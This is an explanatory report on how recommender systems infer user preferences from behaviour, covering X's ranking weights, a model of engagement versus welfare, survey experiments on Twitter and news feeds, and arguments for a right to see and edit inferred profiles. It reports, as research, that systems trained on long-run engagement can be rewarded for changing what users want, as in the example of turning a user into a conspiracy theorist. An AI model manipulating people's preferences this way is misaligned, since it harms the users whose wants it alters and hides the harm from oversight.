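# Revealed and endorsed preferences in user models, and whether people should be able to see and edit what systems infer about them

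## What a user model is, and three meanings of preference

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees next, and AI assistants adapt their answers to the person asking. Both rely on a user model, which is whatever a system stores or computes about a person to predict what they want. Most of the data comes from behaviour. A video feed, for example, can adapt to what a person watches without asking them to fill in a form. But people do things they would rather not do, and a system that relies on their behaviour will give them more of the same. Some companies now show users part of the model and let them change it, and researchers and lawmakers disagree about whether people should have a right to that.

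Dana, an invented user, watches clips of drivers screaming at each other when she can't sleep after midnight. She usually watches to the end and sometimes types an angry reply. In the daytime she scrolls past such clips, and if asked, she would say she'd rather not see them. She also follows a few woodworkers, whose tutorials she likes but seldom comments on. Within weeks, her feed opens with road rage. The system has concluded that Dana likes these clips, though she never said so. This is an inferred preference, and it is a fair conclusion from the system's records.

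### What the model contains

The bottom layer is a log of events: what the system displayed, what Dana opened, and how long she stayed. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed. Before ranking anything, the May 2026 version loads a user's followed topics, mutual follows, IP address and history of posts already served. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, count several thousand inputs, including past engagement, to the ranking network that X made public in 2023. Dana could understand each line of such a log, but she could not learn what the system had concluded by reading thousands of them.

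Many systems compress the log into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the user's tastes. Each item has a vector too. In the framework of *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to estimate how much the user will enjoy the item. Suppose Dana's vector is (0.9, 0.2), a road-rage clip's is (0.8, 0.1) and a tutorial's is (0.1, 0.9). The clip scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the tutorial scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. Real vectors are much longer, and their entries usually have no names because a training process, not a person, chose them, so Dana could download hers and learn nothing from it. She couldn't sensibly edit it either, because lowering the 0.9 would demote every item with a high first entry, including some she may like.

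Topic labels ("road rage", "woodworking") are easy to read, and so are text summaries, a newer form in which a language model writes something like "watches confrontational driving videos late at night". *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points to several research systems that extract such text profiles and let the person edit them. A user model that the person it describes can read and correct is called a scrutable profile.

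The readability of a part of a user model is a poor guide to its importance. The label on Dana's settings page may drive the ranking, or the company may generate the label only for display and use the vector to rank items.

### From prediction to ranking

When someone opens X's main feed, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, scores them, removes those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe. The ranking score is the number that puts the candidates in order. Carroll and colleagues give its usual form:

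score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and k runs over the signals. Each fₖ(u, i) is typically the estimated probability that the user will react to the item in a particular way, such as liking it or replying. Each weight wₖ sets how much that signal counts. Some signals don't depend on the user, such as the likelihood that a post breaks the platform's rules. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) gives source credibility and the diversity of a playlist as other signals the sum can include.

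The following example uses the weights that Li and Gao report for X's 2023 system, leaving aside several other signals. The probabilities for Dana are made up.

| Signal | Weight | Road-rage clip | Woodworking tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Score** | | **0.64** | **0.435** |

The clip ranks first because a reply counts as much as 27 likes and Dana sometimes replies to road rage. The software still predicts that she is four times as likely to like the tutorial. In August 2026 X published new weights, which reduced the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the clip now scores 0.30 and the tutorial 0.35, so the tutorial ranks first even though neither Dana nor the system's estimate of her has changed.

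Platforms typically set the weights through A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of the product and the company compares what the groups do. Li and Gao distinguish forecasting how a user will react from deciding what each reaction is worth, which they call "a judgment made by the platform". A user can therefore object to the ranking without disputing the forecast. For example, Dana may object to how the clip was ranked even if the model is right that Dana will reply to it.

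### What behaviour is supposed to reveal

The practice of inferring what people want from what they do comes from economics. Early theorists explained consumer choice by the pleasure people expected from goods, which no one could measure. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. This was attractive because economists can observe what people buy but not what they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes the passage and adds that economists have largely not followed him in excluding mental states. The core idea is a consistency condition, which Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* puts roughly like this: if a person chooses A when B is available, the choice reveals a preference for A over B, and the person should then choose B only when A is not available.

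In feeds and assistants, a revealed preference is one inferred from behaviour such as clicks or watch time. A recommender's builders can assume that behaviour is a good enough guide to what people want without sharing Samuelson's view of what a preference is. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates the claim that preferences simply are patterns of choice from the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The recommender's assumption is weaker than either. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, find this kind of assumption throughout the design of user models, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes modern recommenders in the same terms.

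Even the weak version requires information that the log doesn't contain, including what the person believed and what else they could have chosen. Beck retells the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict his later food choices badly. Dana's click on a misleading thumbnail is the same sort of evidence. Samuelson's inference also depends on which options were available, and in a feed the platform decides that. At one in the morning, Dana's options may be this clip, the next clip, or putting down the phone. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argue more generally that behaviour may reflect only a lack of meaningful alternatives.

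Dana also watches at night what she skips by day, which, taken at face value, breaks the consistency condition. A defender of revealed preference can repair this by describing the options more finely, so that a clip at midnight and a clip at noon are different goods. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose defence Beck disputes, does this with someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before an important meeting. The repair works for the coffee drinker, but for Dana it only produces a better forecast. A ranking model that takes the hour as an input will learn to save road rage clips for midnight, which is close to the opposite of what she would ask for.

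The refined model still doesn't show whether she is glad to get the clips. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. The eating looks the same either way, and experiments suggest that the second kind of case is common enough on real platforms to matter.

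### What people say and what they stand by

A stated preference is one that a person expresses when asked or by using a setting, such as a star rating, a survey answer, a tap on "not interested", or a typed request. Early recommenders relied heavily on ratings. Ekstrand and Willemsen explain that recommenders later moved to behavioural data because it is abundant, since users produce it without extra effort, and because it successfully predicts what people will do next. They also cite a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix said the company could not use its key measure, people watching films, to distinguish viewers who got value from the service from those who were addicted to it.

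When a user says one thing and does another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. The user may misunderstand their own desires, in which case a system that ignores what they say and follows what they do will recommend well. Or the user may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case the same policy makes things worse. Behavioural data alone isn't enough to determine which is true of Dana.

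The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined terms for the second possibility in a 1971 paper on free will. Teaching notes from Pomona College set out his definitions with page references. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be one's will.

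The last step matters because a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but not to act on it. Similarly, a journalist writing about road-rage videos might want to feel drawn to them without wanting a feed based on that attraction. A second-order desire is therefore too weak a test of what should guide a feed. Here, an endorsed preference is one that a person stands by on reflection and wants to be guided by.

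Frankfurt's three addicts show what a behavioural log does not record. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the craving did not move him. The willing addict takes it and is delighted to be addicted. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no second-order volitions, so he takes it with no view on whether the craving should move him. A record of drug-taking would be the same for all three. Dana at midnight is a mild case of the unwilling addict. Someone else with the same viewing history may be the willing one, and the road-rage feed would suit that person exactly.

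Computer scientists use similar ideas. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a mathematical model of how a platform should weight its signals, defines an item's true value to a user as the value the user would give it on reflection, as opposed to an immediate, automatic preference. Philosophers agree less about what it means to endorse a motive. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister lists as possible answers having a second-order desire, treating the motive as a reason for action, and merely not being alienated from it. There is also a regress, since one can ask whether Dana endorses her endorsement. Frankfurt revised his account more than once in reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. Philosophers also dispute whether reflection should have authority over impulse at all.

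A stated preference is not always an endorsed one, which complicates much of the case for user controls. When Dana joined the platform, she ticked "world news" because it seemed the respectable answer, but she never reads any and, on reflection, doesn't want to. One night, three clips in, she taps "more like this". The tap is a sincere stated preference, but it expresses a desire she wishes did not move her. She tells a survey that the baking contest she watches is junk, though if she thought about it for five minutes she would say she is glad of it, so her behaviour is closer to what she endorses than her words are. Her firmest wish is to stop watching at half past eleven, but she has never stated it because there is no setting for it. Her stated, revealed and endorsed preferences all agree only on woodworking.

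### Seeing, editing and having the edit obeyed

If Dana has a right to do something about the model, that could mean a right to see it, to edit it, or to have the edit take effect. An argument or a law that establishes one of these rights may not establish the others.

What a right to see the model covers depends on what counts as the model. A page showing Dana the label "road rage" would satisfy a narrow version of that right, but it would not tell her how much the label counts, or that replies count for more than likes. Published code does not necessarily provide this information. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's 2025 release where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that the company had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts fell into the two least inspectable of their four classes. X published weights in August 2026, after the release they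 examined. The weights make the platform's general rule easier to check, but they are the same for everyone and contain nothing about Dana.

An explicit edit is an addition, removal or correction that a person makes to their profile. Say Dana deletes "road rage" from hers. The system may record the deletion but keep the event log and the vector. If it computes the probabilities from those, the clip's probability stays at 0.64 and her feed doesn't change.

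For an edit to take effect, something in the score has to move. Carroll and colleagues propose one way, which is to add a term to the formula:

new score = old score + w_control · v(u, i, r)

Here r is the user's request in ordinary language and v estimates how well the item satisfies it. Suppose Dana writes "no road rage", and v is 0.1 for the clip and 0.9 for the tutorial. With w_control at 0.1, the 2023 scores become 0.65 for the clip and 0.525 for the tutorial, so the clip still ranks first even though the system has counted her request. The tutorial moves ahead only once w_control passes about 0.26. (In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined rankings instead of raw scores, which worked better, but the weight plays the same part.) They expect the platform to tune the weight and mention that it could let the user do so. Whoever sets the weight decides whether the system treats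 Dana's edit as an instruction or as one more piece of evidence.

Each right can also exist without the one before it. A "not interested" button lets people change a profile they have never seen. A profile that people can see but not edit still has some use, since Dana might dislike what hers shows and leave her phone in the kitchen.

The right to have an edit obeyed is the most demanding of them, and it covers whatever people state, whether or not they endorse it. A platform that treated every edit as binding would have to obey the tap at one in the morning as well as the deletion the next day. If Dana banned road rage in March and then watched a road rage clip that a friend sent her in April, the platform would also have to decide whether those forty seconds count as new evidence against her edit or whether the edit holds until she withdraws it.

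## How behaviour can misstate what people want: one model and two experiments

The host at the party can't tell from an empty bowl whether the guest wanted more chips, and a platform with a log of watched clips has the same problem. In a mathematical model of this problem by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can still make them worse off by giving them more of what they watch. Researchers have tested whether real feeds do this by asking people about the tweets that Twitter picked for them, and by recommending news articles according to what people would ideally like to read.

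### A user with two systems

The model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 is reflective, decides whether to open the app, and wants to watch only a limited amount. Psychologists use these names in a richer sense, but this division is enough for the model.

Suppose Dana opens her feed and clips arrive one at a time. Four numbers describe her session:

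- v̄ is the average value of a clip to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of what Dana would otherwise do in that time, such as sleeping.
- q is the probability, after each clip, that system 2 wants to go on. Otherwise it is done for the night, and further clips are worth nothing to it. The paper's name for q is the span of the content.
- p is the probability that a clip appeals to system 1. The paper's name for p is moreishness, from the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

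System 1 is faster, so if a clip appeals to it, Dana watches the next one automatically, even if system 2 was done long ago. If the clip doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 decides, and Dana leaves if system 2 is done.

This gives the session two phases. The first lasts until system 2 is done. Since that happens with probability 1 − q after each clip, the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each clip is worth v̄ − W to Dana once she subtracts the sleep she gives up. In the second phase only system 1 keeps her there. It lasts p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each clip costs her W, because she loses the sleep and gets nothing for it. Adding the phases gives two averages:

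time spent = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

If the second line is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The platform can observe only the first quantity.

### How time can rise while welfare falls

Suppose the platform changes its clips in a way that raises only p. The term p/(1 − p) is added to time spent, but in the welfare line it is multiplied by −W, so each additional clip Dana watches lowers her welfare by exactly W. Raising q instead lengthens the first phase, which increases both time spent and welfare as long as v̄ is greater than W.

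Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 1.5 and q is 0.9. System 2 then wants ten clips on average, each with a net value of 0.5, for a total of 5. If p is 0.5, Dana watches one more clip than she wanted, which lowers her welfare to 4. The table starts from this case and shows three changes the platform could make.

| Version of the feed | p | q | Clips per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
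| Clips stay worthwhile for longer | 0.5 | 0.917 | 13 | 5 |
| Clips are harder to stop watching | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 2 |
| Clips are harder still to stop watching | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions look the same in an A/B test that measures session length, because both take Dana from 11 clips to 13. A company that treats time spent as a measure of satisfaction would be equally willing to launch either, although one makes her better off and the other halves her welfare.

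If the company keeps raising p, time spent peaks at 15 clips when p is five-sixths, as the last row shows. Dana's welfare is then exactly zero, and she stops using the app if p goes any higher. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the version that keeps people longest always leaves them with zero welfare. They connect this result to people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts. The company would see engagement, its main measure, rise steadily and then drop to zero without warning.

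The problem comes from the data, so better motives would not help. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plugin that reorders a feed for the user's benefit. If the user's activity is its only data, it too will promote whatever holds attention.

Raising p can sometimes benefit users, because clips that pull harder may also be better. If v̄ rises with p, say as 1.5 + 0.4p, then Dana's welfare rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 5 at p = 0.75. Users can also spend more time and be worse off without any impulsive watching, as when a site offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, if the content that maximises time is worse for the user than some alternative, it either has a stronger pull or holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Where no content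 has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users.

A platform needs other information to find out which situation it is in. It could ask people how long they meant to stay. In the third row, Dana wanted ten clips and watched 13, and the gap of three is p/(1 − p), so the platform could calculate from her answer that p is 0.75. Asking people how satisfied they were after long and short sessions can mislead. Beyond a certain length, Dana's longer sessions in the third row are better on average, because q is still higher than p and a very long session usually means that system 2 was interested. A company could find that correlation and take it as reassurance about a change that halved her welfare.

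### What the model assumes about the true self

The welfare formula has no term for what system 1 enjoys. A clip's appeal to system 1 affects only whether Dana keeps watching. Kleinberg and colleagues write that one could describe such a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and that they choose to treat those of system 2 as the "actual" ones.

The result depends on that choice. If each clip in the second phase gives Dana pleasure worth 1.2, and that pleasure counts towards her welfare, she gains 0.2 from each clip after subtracting 1 for lost sleep. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 then increases her welfare from 5.2 to 5.6, whereas under the original formula it falls from 4 to 2. Someone who thinks impulsive pleasure is as good as any other could accept every step of the derivation and still reject the conclusion.

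*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents this disagreement as a fictional meeting at a technology company. One executive proposes that the product should minimise the regret people feel when they look back on what they did. A libertarian colleague objects that it is disrespectful to override what someone wants now in favour of what the company infers they would ideally want, and that people sometimes just want to indulge themselves. The company's ethicist objects that regret is a poor guide, because the person might have regretted the alternative even more. If Dana has said what she wants, nobody has to infer it, so the libertarian's objection is much weaker, but the ethicist's still applies.

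The model also assumes that people forecast well. System 2 knows how much a visit is worth on average, including the time it will lose to system 1, so Dana leaves as soon as her welfare turns negative. A person who underestimated that lost time would keep visiting even though it made them worse off, and the company would never see the sudden drop. The model also treats tastes as fixed, so it leaves out habits that build up over months. It shows that engagement and welfare can diverge even when a platform means well, but not how often they do.

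### Twitter's ranking and what its users asked for

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for such a gap on Twitter (now X). Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered each person's page while it collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then answered questions about all of these tweets, about twenty in total, in random order.

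A feed may be angry simply because its owner follows angry people, so the study compared each participant's ranked timeline with their own chronological one. The difference between the two shows what the ranking added to the participant's choices about whom to follow. Participants also answered questions about each tweet separately, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

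The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary from tweet to tweet. Psychologists often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Ranked compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
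| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked timeline also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading its political tweets, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). One of the predictions that Milli and colleagues had registered in advance failed. They expected the ranked timeline to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that a platform designed to bring people back would cheer them up. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

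The last row of the table bears most directly on the gap between revealed and stated preferences, and its effects are smaller than those for anger. Across all tweets, people liked the ranked timeline a little better than the chronological one. The ranked timeline did worse only for political tweets. The paper's discussion opens with the claim that the algorithm "does not cater to users' stated preferences", which is somewhat stronger than these results support. They do support the claim that time spent was a misleading measure of what people wanted. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time with the ranked timeline, yet by their own account it gave them very little more of what they wanted overall, and less of it in politics.

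### A timeline built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the tweets in this timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile.

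The drawback is that almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing readers fewer tweets by the other political side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new timeline also didn't detectably change how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

This result complicates the idea that bias comes from impulse and that reflection removes it. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement favoured a person's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced the favouritism. Political loyalty may be different because people stand by it when they think about it. If so, a feed based on what people endorse could be more one-sided than one based on their clicks, and someone who objects to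 that one-sidedness is no longer objecting on the user's behalf.

The researchers avoided much of the problem with a small change to the method, breaking ties against hostile tweets instead of at random. Hostility fell sharply, and people did not see more tweets from their own side. The tie-break reflects the designer's preference, not the user's, but it applies only where the user has expressed none. All of these results come from reordering some twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find polite posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

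### X's ranking since the audit

The tweets in the audit are from early 2023, and X has since replaced the system that ranked them. One later audit covers part of the interval. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked participants how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values that each post expressed. They compared the two using correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Participants' stated values had a moderate correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed. Their correlation with the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts was slightly negative, at −0.15.

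The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, Epstein and colleagues found a very small positive match for Republicans, so the finding is secure only for Democrats. Participants also thought the ranking fitted their values better than it did.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values well, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats ran slightly against their values. Because X gave predicted replies so much weight, a person who argued with posts they couldn't stand would be shown more of them, and each new reply would add to the effect. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The analysis of participants' own behaviour used 961 reactions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of the recorded reactions, which would mean about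 65 replies. Values are also only a rough guide to what belongs in a feed, since someone who puts caring for others above everything else may still want the football scores. The earlier audit's question about individual tweets comes closer to measuring what people want to see.

Both sets of feeds predate X's current ranking system. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, said AI alone had driven the ranking since November 2025. According to the code that X released in May 2026, a single large model uses a person's past reactions to predict how they will react to each post, and the engineers have removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant. A post's score is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions. These include some stated preferences, such as tapping "not interested" or muting, blocking or reporting someone, and a higher predicted chance of any of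 these lowers the score.

A predicted tap on "not interested" may now lower a post's score a great deal. Peter Mick, an X user, reads each release of the code with the help of an AI assistant. His December 2026 thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, while the weight on a like is 0.708. On those figures, a 1% chance that Dana taps "not interested" cancels a 79% chance that she likes the post. But if she never taps the button, X's model has to estimate that chance from her other behaviour and from people like her, so she could dislike road rage for years without the penalty becoming large. Mick also describes labels for posts that fish for replies, which would remove the points those posts get for predicted replies, but he could not confirm from the public code that X has switched this on.

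Another change moves back towards relying on behaviour. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately, with uncertain effects on what people see. Finishing an article is probably better evidence of a reader's interest than an angry reply is. But in the two-system model, time spent goes up by the same amount whether the content has become better or merely harder to leave.

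### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders and randomly assigned people to them, whereas an audit compares feeds that already exist. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from only a person's responses to the other 42.

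In the main study, 6,488 new participants went through the 42 posts and said how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. Each then got one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. One group got the article the models predicted they would actually want most, another got the article the models predicted they would ideally want most, and a third got a random article. The recommender based on actual preferences was more likely to pick an article about a celebrity paternity scandal, and the one based on ideal preferences was more likely to pick an article with personal finance tips.

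The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders picked different articles. They could choose the recommended article or one drawn at random from the ten. When the recommended article matched their actual preference, 52% chose it, compared with 40% when it matched their ideal preference. Everyone then read the recommended article, so that the later answers would not come only from people who had chosen it. All measures except the choice and the payment used scales from 1 to 7.

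| Outcome | Matched to actual preference | Matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

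People were less inclined to pick the article matched to their ideal preferences and enjoyed it less, but they thought it had done them more good. This is what we would expect from the two-system model. The commercial results matter more to a company, and they are the weakest in the table. The difference in willingness to use the service again is less than a fifth of a point, and both averages are below the middle of the scale. The only one of the study's eleven predictions to fail was that the article matched to actual preferences would make people more inclined to read similar articles in future.

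The design probably makes the conflict look bigger than it is in ordinary reading, since Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed. Even so, if the three groups were of similar size, the two recommenders' picks matched for roughly four people in ten, so those people faced no trade-off.

The experiment may also have underestimated the loss of clicks. When Khambatta and colleagues tried the two recommenders on the first group of participants, the "actual" choice beat the "ideal" choice by only 4 points on how much people actually wanted to read it, while the "ideal" choice won by 15 points on how much they ideally wanted to. The experiment therefore compared a strong "ideal" recommender with a rather weak "actual" one. A platform with years of records on each user could presumably find more tempting articles than those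 in this study, and would lose more than 12 percentage points of clicks by giving them up.

Both models, including the one of what people actually wanted, were trained on answers to questions. In this report's terms, the study compares two kinds of stated preference, and only the decision to take the recommended article is behaviour. An ideal is also not quite the same as an endorsed preference. Dana, for example, would probably have given world news a high ideal rating.

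### Whether survey answers are any better

All of this evidence relies on asking people questions, and their answers are also biased. Lyngs and colleagues point out that people choose differently when the same options are presented as losses or as gains, and that their answers depend on when they are asked. People may also say whatever sounds respectable. A defender of behavioural data could accept that clicks and answers disagree but argue that the answers are inaccurate.

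The Twitter audit deals with part of this. Each participant rated both timelines, so a habit of saying yes to everything would affect both equally, and the random order made it hard to favour one. The findings about anger and hostility don't rest only on participants' impressions, since GPT-4 labelled the same tweets and produced a similar pattern. But there is no outside check on whether someone wants to see a tweet. If people are embarrassed to admit that they enjoy political fights, they will reject the tweets that the ranking promotes, and the audit will record a gap that doesn't exist.

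The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from the answers suggests that embarrassment can't explain everything. It still included insults against the other side, which people trying to look fair-minded would have rejected first. Fatigue after twenty sets of questions is harder to dismiss, though the researchers dropped participants who failed attention checks. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall, which affects how far the results apply to other people.

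Random assignment in the news experiment rules out the possibility that different sorts of people received different sorts of article. Each participant saw only one recommendation, so they could not compare two or easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The questions are a weakness, because people may say an article about saving money made them better off just because such articles are meant to do that. But participants also said they enjoyed the less worthy articles more, so they were not simply flattering themselves. Their answers about whether they would pay or return are less likely to reflect how worthy an article seemed, but nobody had to do either, and the test lasted only one sitting.

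The two-system model suggests that how often people open the app might settle some of this, because opening it is system 2's decision. People who visit less often but stay longer each time are probably getting less from it, whatever they say in a survey. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that platforms look at visit frequency and visit length together. This test can fail, because a clip in a message from a friend can draw Dana into the feed before she has decided anything.

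The doubts about surveys also apply to explicit edits, since an edit is a stated preference too. Dana may delete "road rage" because she is tired of it or because the label embarrasses her. But unlike a survey answer, an edit changes what she sees the next evening, provided the platform acts on it. If she deleted the label only for appearances, she will miss the clips and can restore it.

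## The argument for a right to see and change an inferred profile

Dana can delete a label, or restore it later, only if the company shows it to her. The evidence that clicks are an inaccurate measure of what people want gives companies a reason to ask users what they want more often, but it doesn't show that users have a right to anything. Showing that takes further premises about what Dana knows, what matters to her, or what the company owes her. Four arguments supply such premises, and they support different rights.

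### Four arguments

The argument from accuracy is the simplest:

1. A system infers what Dana wants from records that leave out what she believed, what else she could have done, and whether she was glad afterwards.
2. Dana knows some of these things.
3. A mistaken profile leads the system to serve her badly.
4. Therefore, she should be able to see the profile and correct it.

This supports a right to see and edit the profile, but not a right to have the edit obeyed. If the aim is a correct profile, Dana's edit is evidence that the company may weigh against the rest. For someone who misunderstands their own desires, the most accurate profile might be one that overrides their corrections. How much weight an edit deserves depends largely on what the entry is about. The system has hundreds of observations and is probably the better judge of whether Dana will finish a road-rage clip at one in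 the morning, but she has most of the evidence about whether she would like to be shown one.

The argument from autonomy asks for more:

1. People have a strong interest in being guided by wants they endorse.
2. A feed affects what people do next, and it ranks items by the wants it attributes to them.
3. Dana is better placed than the platform to know which of her wants she endorses.
4. Therefore, she should be able to tell the system which wants to follow, and the system should follow them.

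In this argument, the right to have an edit obeyed matters most, and seeing the profile is only a means to it. Ekstrand and Willemsen make a milder case. They borrow the idea of reciprocity, the give and take of a conversation between equals, from Ursula Franklin's writing on technology. Without it, users can only take or leave what they get. But Ekstrand and Willemsen recommend it as good design and don't claim a right to it. They want what users say to count alongside expert judgement and behavioural data, and accept that designers must balance it against their own vision of the product.

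A third argument concerns systems that change the preferences they then measure. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how this can happen without anyone intending it. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one anyway, he rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later one at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. Training a system to maximise the total over three or more steps therefore favours converting Bob, although he would have refused at the start. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to maximise a total over many steps, have roughly this objective, with engagement as the rating. The argument from protection runs:

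1. Training on long-run engagement can reward a system for changing what a person wants.
2. After such a change, the person's behaviour fits the profile, so behavioural data won't reveal that anything went wrong.
3. A person who can inspect the profile and reject parts of it has a check that doesn't depend on how they behave in the feed.
4. Therefore, people should have that check, and their rejections should affect the ranking.

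This supports all three rights, because the loop would continue if Dana could only look at the profile. The first premise is weaker for systems that maximise only the next reaction, since they have fewer ways to gain by changing someone. But a short horizon also rewards clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and reduces trust in the platform only later. Carroll and colleagues give this as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Changing the horizon therefore doesn't replace giving users a check.

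The argument from accountability is about what people owe each other:

1. Some inferences are judgements that can cost a person money, work or reputation.
2. Anyone who makes such a judgement about someone owes them reasons and a chance to answer.
3. Nobody can answer a judgement they don't know about.
4. Therefore, people should be able to see these inferences, learn the grounds for them, and contest them.

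The argument supports giving people a chance to respond to what a system infers about them, which is less than a right to edit it. Similarly, a bank can owe an applicant its reasons without owing them the loan. The argument also gives Dana no claim over trivial entries, such as the one recording that she likes baking contests.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt turned the accountability argument into a legal proposal. They observe that people in Europe have some control over the data companies collect about them, but very little over how companies evaluate it. The European Court of Justice has applied the rights of access and correction mainly to the input data. An exam candidate, for example, can use these rights to check that their script is complete, but not to challenge the reasoning behind the mark.

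Access to her log would leave Dana with the same limit. She did watch those clips, so she would find nothing in it to correct. She might not be able to guess what the company had concluded, because companies can draw unexpected conclusions, such as whether someone is creditworthy from how they click. A company can also build a profile from anonymous data or other people's data and then apply it to her. Wachter and Mittelstadt mention a supermarket trolley that suggests products based on what is already in it and how fast the shopper pushes it, without needing to identify the shopper.

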